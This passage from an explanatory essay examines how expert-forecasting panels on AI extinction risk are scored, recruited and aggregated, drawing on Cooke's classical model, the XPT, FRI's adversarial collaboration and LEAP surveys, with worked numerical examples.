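An expert could get a decent calibration score with ranges so wide that they are useless. The informativeness score therefore rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the organiser takes a range wide enough to include all the experts' numbers and the true value, and works out what share of it, *w*ᵢ, lies in each of the expert's four intervals. Informativeness is the average over all questions of

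Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *w*ᵢ).

In a simple example, three experts answer ten seed questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume each expert gives the same three numbers every time: 20, 50 and 80 for Ada; 40, 50 and 60 for Ben; and 10, 50 and 90 for Cleo.

| Expert | True values in each interval, lowest to highest | Calibration | Informativeness | Share of total weight |
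|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 89% |
| Ben | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 1% |
| Cleo | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 10% |

For Ada, *D* is 0.044, so 2*ND* is 0.89 and the calibration score is 0.83. Ben's ranges are five times as informative as hers, but six of the ten true values fell outside them, when he should have expected one. All ten true values fell inside Cleo's ranges, but her ranges cover most of the scale. The model also allows a cut-off below which an expert gets no weight, and any ordinary cut-off would exclude Ben.

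With only ten questions, luck has a large effect on the scores. Perfectly calibrated experts would get calibration scores spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, because the score is a p-value. Two such experts could score 0.8 and 0.2 by chance, which would give the first four times the weight of the second. The model is good at identifying people like Ben, but small differences among reasonable experts mean little.

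### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

If organisers use the same seed questions to set forecasters' weights and to test those weights, the weights will look better than they are. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, raised this problem in 2008. Abigail Colson and Cooke addressed it in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), which covers 33 professional studies. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of those studies when tested on the questions used to set the weights.

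The cross-validation used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them, averaging the results over every possible split. With ten questions, for example, eight set the weights and two tested them, in all 45 combinations. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if neither method were better.

Performance weighting scored better on the held-out questions because it produced narrower ranges. Its forecasts were only about 75% as well calibrated as the equally weighted ones but about twice as informative, so it came out ahead when the two scores were multiplied. Someone deciding how much vaccine to order might well accept worse calibration in exchange for more informative forecasts. That exchange looks worse for existential risk, because those forecasts are meant to describe unlikely extremes, and a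 narrower range is more likely to leave them out.

These tests also compare seed questions with other seed questions. The quantities clients wanted to know about seldom became observable, so the results provide little evidence of whether the weights helped estimate them.

### Ice sheets in 2100

Climate scientists have used the model on a hazard with a horizon as long as the XPT's. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Jonathan Bamber, Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues asked 22 experts how much melting and sliding ice from Greenland and Antarctica would add to sea levels. They weighted the experts by their answers to seed questions about ice and climate.

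If the world warms by 5°C, the combined forecast for 2100 has a median of 51 centimetres and a 5% chance of exceeding 178 centimetres. For 2°C, the figures are 26 and 81 centimetres. Even these carefully weighted experts were very unsure, and their uncertainty grew quickly after 2100. By 2200, their 95th percentile for 5°C of warming was 7.5 metres.

Nobody can check the forecasts for 2100 yet, so the study doesn't show that the weights work that far ahead. But it has an important advantage over a panel on AI, because satellites already measure the ice sheets losing mass, so a seed question can concern an earlier stage of the same process. An expert who understands how much ice a glacier lost last decade probably knows something relevant about how much it will lose in the next. That knowledge could become less useful if the ice sheets enter a phase nobody has observed, such as the rapid collapse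 in Antarctica behind the most extreme estimates.

### What would a seed question about AI risk look like?

A test with known answers would have to ask for quantities that experts can reason about but can't look up. AI companies could supply many of these, such as the score a finished but unreleased model achieved on a benchmark, or how many of 1,000 attempts to get past a model's safeguards succeeded in an unpublished test. Experts on regulation could estimate how many companies missed a reporting deadline. Chatbots can now find most published figures in seconds, so the test would need unpublished answers or supervised sessions.

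Such questions would cover only part of the disagreement. In Hadshar's summary of the XPT teams' arguments, the two central disputes are whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way to cause a catastrophe or kill everyone. Benchmark results are relevant to the first. On the second, sceptics pointed out how hard it would be to reach the millions of people who live in remote places, while worried participants suggested engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or technologies that don't exist yet. No seed question tests who is right about that. Organisers could ask about past epidemics or attacks on infrastructure, but an expert on those could still be wrong about what an AI system would try to do.

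The weights could still change the final estimate a lot. Suppose Ada puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1%, Ben at 10% and Cleo at 1%. Their plain average is 3.7%, and the weighted average is about 0.28%. If Ada and Ben swapped estimates but kept their seed scores, the weighted average would be about 9%. Ten seed questions about benchmarks would have changed the answer about thirtyfold, although they only tested whether the experts' 5% and 95% limits were sound. Testing whether events an expert rates at 1% happen 1% of the time takes far more questions, since even a hundred such forecasts, if accurate, would produce only about one event.

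None of the main AI panels weights its experts by their scores on seed questions. LEAP is the best placed to try it, because its panellists have already forecast many quantities in AI and some of those forecasts can now be scored. FRI could weight the experts by their scores on the questions that resolve first, then test those weights on questions that resolve later. If the weights mostly reflected a few lucky guesses about one benchmark, they would probably not improve the forecasts on the later questions.

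## How much does the choice of participants change the risk estimate?

An organiser who never scores anyone still gives more weight to the opinions of whichever group has more people on the panel. How much this matters depends on how the organiser combines the answers.

### A panel with only two opinions

Suppose a panel of 100 experts and superforecasters estimates the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Every expert says 3% and every superforecaster says 0.38%, their groups' median forecasts in the XPT. Nobody changes their forecast, so only the mix of experts and superforecasters can change the panel's result.

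| Experts among the 100 | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.04% | 0.64% | 0.38% |
| 49 | 1.66% | 1.05% | 0.38% |
| 50 | 1.69% | 1.07% | 1.69% |
| 51 | 1.72% | 1.10% | 3% |
| 75 | 2.35% | 1.80% | 3% |

To get the geometric mean of odds, the organiser turns each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root for *n* people, and turns the result back into a probability. With equal numbers of experts and superforecasters, that gives

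√(0.03093 × 0.003815) ≈ 0.01086,

or a probability of about 1.07%.

Replacing two superforecasters with two experts, which raises the number of experts from 49 to 51, multiplies the median by eight but barely changes the other two measures. Opinions vary within real groups, so their medians change more gradually, but they can still change quickly if few people hold views between those of the two camps.

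Drop-out can have the same effect as recruitment. If the XPT's groups had been this uniform, its initial 80 experts and 89 superforecasters would have had a mean of 1.62%, and the roughly 39 experts and 72 superforecasters left at the end would have had a mean of 1.30%. A reader might mistake this drop of about a fifth for a change of opinion.

The aggregation method also determines which individuals matter most. If ten people say 0.1% and an eleventh says 65%, the eleventh answer raises the mean from 0.1% to 6% but only doubles the geometric mean of odds, to 0.2%. If the eleventh person instead says one in a billion, the mean hardly changes but the geometric mean falls to 0.03%. Both extreme answers come from a later FRI project. Averaging probabilities therefore gives a lot of influence to the most alarmed person on the panel, while taking the geometric mean of odds gives it to the most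 dismissive.

### Who agrees to take part

People choose whether to join, and their reasons may be related to what they believe. There are plausible stories in both directions.

Someone who already thinks extinction is a serious possibility has an obvious motive to spend four months forecasting it, while a machine learning professor who finds the subject silly will probably decline the invitation. This self-selection would raise the experts' median estimate, and the large share of XPT experts who had been to an EA meetup is consistent with it.

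But the most worried experts may also have been missing. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone within twenty years, and who works on preventing it, may see a forecasting tournament as a distraction. The absence of such experts would lower the experts' median. There is no direct evidence of how many experts declined for this reason.

Superforecasters also chose whether to take part. The three who turned Karger down because they disagreed with the experts would probably have lowered the group's median and widened the gap with the experts. The effect would have been small, because adding three very low forecasts to 89 others moves the median only about a place and a half down the ranking. It would matter only if many more superforecasters had refused for the same reason without saying so.

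A hypothetical example shows how much uneven participation could change a panel's estimate. Suppose a fifth of a field's researchers put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% and the rest put it at 1%, so the field's mean estimate is 2.8%. In LEAP, people with ties to effective altruism were about 2.4 times as likely as others to take part. If the same were true of the worried researchers, they would make up 37.5% of the panel and its mean would be 4.4%. If they were instead only 0.4 times as likely as others to join, as staff at top AI laboratories were in LEAP, they would make up 9% of the panel and its mean would be 1.8%. The median would be 1% in both cases, and would rise to 10% only if the worried researchers were more than four times as likely as the others to join.

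Recruiting people who worry about one risk may also raise a panel's estimates of other risks. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said XPT participants' beliefs about different risks were correlated, perhaps because some people see the world as fragile and others see it as resilient. So a panel that attracts people through their interest in AI could also produce a higher estimate for nuclear war.

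Personality could affect both who joins a panel and what they believe about the risk. One reader of the XPT results suggested that the experts who joined such a long tournament were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and that this openness also made them more receptive to arguments for extinction this century. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that early reviewers of its next project, on AI, suspected something similar of the participants who were worried about AI. Its staff noticed that the sceptics in that project spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, which may mean that they were more conscientious. Nobody has tested either idea with a personality questionnaire.

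The Forecasting Research Institute found that worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. This apparent personality difference may also come from the position they were defending. As one commenter pointed out, someone who predicts a break with history can't rely on precedent and has to argue from theory, whereas a sceptic can say that nothing like this has ever happened. Asking the same people about a subject where precedent supports the worried group would help show whether that group favours theory in general or only when its position requires it.

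### Evidence that could separate these explanations

FRI could check one explanation with data it already has, because the XPT's survey asked participants whether they had attended an EA meetup. The tournament report describes separate forecasts for domain experts and other experts, but mentions no split by meetup attendance.

Community membership would explain much of the gap if experts who had never attended a meetup gave estimates close to the superforecasters', and very little if their estimates were about the same as the attendees'. The groups would be small. If AI experts attended at the same 42% rate as the whole expert group, about 13 of the 32 had been to a meetup and 19 had not. Only about eight superforecasters had been to one.

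The comparison wouldn't show whether going to meetups makes people worried or worried people go to meetups. That matters a great deal for deciding whether to believe attendees, but not for sampling. In either case, if attendees are more worried and the panel has too many of them, its median is too high as a measure of expert opinion.

Learning about people who never joined requires a different design. An organiser could ask for one forecast in the first email, before describing the project, to get answers from some of the people who later decline. The organiser could also invite a random half of the list to a study of existential risk and the other half to a study of long-run technology, then ask both groups the same questions. If the first group's median risk estimate is higher, the topic is attracting worried people.

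Varying the pay at random would help with the busy experts. For instance, an organiser invites two random samples of 1,000 researchers. At a low fee, 70 people join and their mean estimate is 4%. At a high fee, 140 join and the mean is 3%. If everyone who would accept the low fee would also accept the high one, the extra 70 people have a mean of

(140 × 3% − 70 × 4%) / 70 = 2%.

In this example, the people who needed more persuasion are less worried, which would suggest that those who still said no are less worried too. If the extra recruits were more worried, that would support the explanation about busy safety researchers.

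### Different crowds in the same period

Published estimates from 2022 differ a lot between groups of forecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Metaculus crowd put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 30% that summer, on a question much like the XPT's. The XPT's superforecasters put it at 9% and its experts at 20%. Metaculus users and superforecasters both forecast as a hobby or a job, so the threefold gap between their estimates can't come from a simple contrast between forecasters and specialists.

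Astral Codex Ten tentatively attributes the gap to Metaculus being especially popular with rationalists, an online community that has discussed the dangers of AI for many years. That is plausible, but we would then expect a particularly large gap on AI. Metaculus's estimate for an AI catastrophe was 6%, about three times the superforecasters' 2%, which is much the same ratio as for all causes together. It was also half the XPT experts' 12%. The questions weren't identical, so small differences in these ratios are hard to interpret.

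By the following summer, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the Metaculus estimate for AI had risen from 6% to 15%. The few XPT forecasters whom FRI contacted again in May 2023 mostly kept their old estimates. Metaculus users may have paid more attention to the news. Part of the rise could also come from a change in who was forecasting, since anyone can join or leave Metaculus and the new models may have attracted people who were already worried.

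FRI's risk estimates also vary with the experts it asks. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk to find events that would change their minds about extinction. These experts' average estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 17%, while the median AI expert in the XPT said 3%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a few very high answers usually raise a mean above the median. But McCaslin and colleagues describe their experts as highly concerned about existential risk, so the group was unlikely to average as low as 3%.

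The choice of participants also affected which evidence looked important. Experts in that project tended to find it informative to ask whether researchers had succeeded in aligning AI (making it pursue the goals its developers intend). The eight superforecasters who rated questions cared more about concrete harm, such as AI causing large numbers of deaths. This evidence is weak because the groups were small, but an organiser who lets one group write the questions may produce a tournament that the other group finds irrelevant.

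### Recruiting people for their views

FRI's 2023 project chose its 22 participants because they disagreed about AI risk. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call it an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together, usually with a neutral moderator, to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, came from the XPT. Each had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, had written good explanations and seemed easy to work with. For the 11 concerned participants, the organisers wanted people they expected to put the chance above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew about AI. Several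 of the concerned participants also had strong public records on short-run questions. The organisers therefore chose the sceptics by their existing forecasts, but the concerned group mostly by reputation.

The project was partly a reply to critics of the XPT who thought its participants had not properly engaged with each other. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side, summarised that person's view and looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. This could be because worried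 experts are busier, but there are other possible explanations.

They forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% | 3% |
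| Sceptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% | 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% | 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% | 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another raised one only to correct a typing error. The ratio between the two groups' medians fell from 250 to about 167.

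Even this small shift had little to do with argument. Three of the six people who lowered their forecasts said that governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously after GPT-4 came out. Another had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans arrived. One had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason.

Participants in other adversarial collaborations don't often report a clear change of mind either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars can usually run an experiment together and see the result, which FRI's participants couldn't do for an event in 2100.

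### What a panel like this can estimate

By the end of the adversarial collaboration, sceptics and concerned participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of their disagreement. A broader definition of disaster explains some, but not most, of the gap between their estimates. The median sceptic put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years at 1%, while the median concerned participant put it at 32%.

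The two groups also expected events to move at very different speeds after powerful AI arrives. They were asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute part of this gap to different starting assumptions. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the many large mammals that disappeared once a more intelligent species reached their continent.

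One of the events that would most change each group's opinion was its own peers changing their minds. That may be reasonable, since trusted peers usually have reasons for changing their views. But it also means the 11 people on one side aren't 11 independent sources of evidence, and an organiser would learn less from adding more people from the same circle than the larger number suggests.

A panel like this can't estimate the risk itself or what experts as a whole think about it. There were 11 people on each side and the two groups' estimates didn't overlap, so the median of all 22 was halfway between the most worried sceptic and the least worried concerned participant. That was 3.5% at the start (halfway between 3% and 4%) and 2.2% at the end (halfway between 2% and 2.4%). Each median was calculated from two people's answers, and the other 20 affected it only by being above or below it.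 The pooled mean, about 14.5% at the start and 12.1% at the end, also depends on the decision to recruit equal numbers from each side.

The lack of convergence may not apply to people with less settled opinions. FRI left out anyone whose estimate it expected to fall between 1% and 10%, a range that includes the median estimate of the XPT's AI experts. Someone at 3% with no public position might change their estimate a lot, in either direction, after 50 hours of good arguments.

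It is also impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from forecasting skill, professional training or prior opinion, because all the concerned participants were domain experts and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their study. A panel that added a dozen worried superforecasters and a dozen unworried AI researchers to the usual groups could begin to separate these causes. FRI already plans to recruit more people who think AI will soon transform the world, because its expert panels have included fewer of them than it expected.

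### Questions on which the groups agree

On some questions, the mix of participants makes almost no difference. In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the median year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The median of a combined group always lies between the medians of its parts, so any mix of these two groups would have given a median between 2047 and 2050. In the XPT, by contrast, experts expected a broadly similar milestone 14 years earlier than superforecasters did.

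The condition "before 2100" may hide some disagreement. If one group gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving before 2100 and another gives it 50%, both could still name 2050 as their median year under that condition. The first group's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2050 would then be 45%, and the second's would be 25%. An organiser therefore needs to publish the chance of arrival next to the median year.

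FRI staff say that superforecasters and domain experts have also been fairly close on the risk that AI will help someone cause a biological disaster, and on AI-enabled cyberattacks. FRI did some of the work on cyberattacks privately, so outsiders can't check all of it.

Astral Codex Ten noticed that the XPT's groups agreed where they had clear historical data, such as on global warming and how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency, and disagreed about things that had never happened. That fits the XPT well but doesn't seem to fully explain agreement about AGI or AI-assisted pandemics, which have no historical record. Perhaps questions about AI and biology divide more easily into steps that both groups can check, such as whether a model gives useful laboratory advice. Superforecasters may also have adopted the experts' published views, in which case their forecasts add little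 independent evidence.

Forecasters who agree about AGI can still disagree about extinction. Both sides in the adversarial collaboration expected very powerful AI by 2100, but their estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed more than a hundredfold. An organiser can worry less about the mix of participants when a panel forecasts capabilities than when it forecasts extinction, where the estimate may depend almost entirely on who takes part.

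### One figure or two?

Karger argues for publishing each group's figure so that people in policy debates can see where they stand. Someone can say that they are much less worried than the experts, or more worried than the superforecasters, and explain why. They can't do that with a figure of 1.69%, which nobody on the imaginary panel believes. Separate figures also have the advantage that one group's median doesn't change when members of the other group drop out. The two groups' short-run accuracy in the XPT was about equal overall, so it gives organisers no obvious reason to weight either group more heavily.

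CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* makes a more radical objection to a single number. It argues that most of the uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance, not chance, and that probability isn't always the best way to express it. For example, if one side of a die certainly has a star and three others might, the chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. CSET proposes reporting both ends of the range, which it calls belief and plausibility, so that decision-makers can see how much is unknown. For AI risk, though, somebody has to set those ends, so the choice of participants still matters. A panel of sceptics and a panel of worried researchers would probably disagree about which outcomes are plausible.

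Those who prefer a pooled figure can reply that a government has one budget and must act on some probability, even an unstated one. Given only a range or a pair of medians, ministers may pick whichever figure supports the policy they already wanted. Pooling also cancels some individual errors, as it did on the XPT's short-term questions. And if a decision-maker thinks each group is equally likely to be right, the correct probability for calculating an expected loss is the plain average, 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 0.38% = 1.69%. This average can be correct even if no panellist holds that view, just as the average roll of a die is 3.5 even though no single roll can produce it.

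The pooled figure is only as good as its weights, and organisers shouldn't let the number of people who happened to accept an invitation set them. They could fix the weights before recruiting anyone, say half for each group, and publish the group medians as well. Readers who disagree with the weights can then use their own. For example, take an official who would fund a safety programme if the chance of extinction were above 1%. With a weight *w* on the experts, the average is above 1% if

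0.38 + 2.62*w* > 1,

so *w* has to be more than about 0.24. The official doesn't need to decide which group is right, only whether the experts deserve at least a quarter of the weight.
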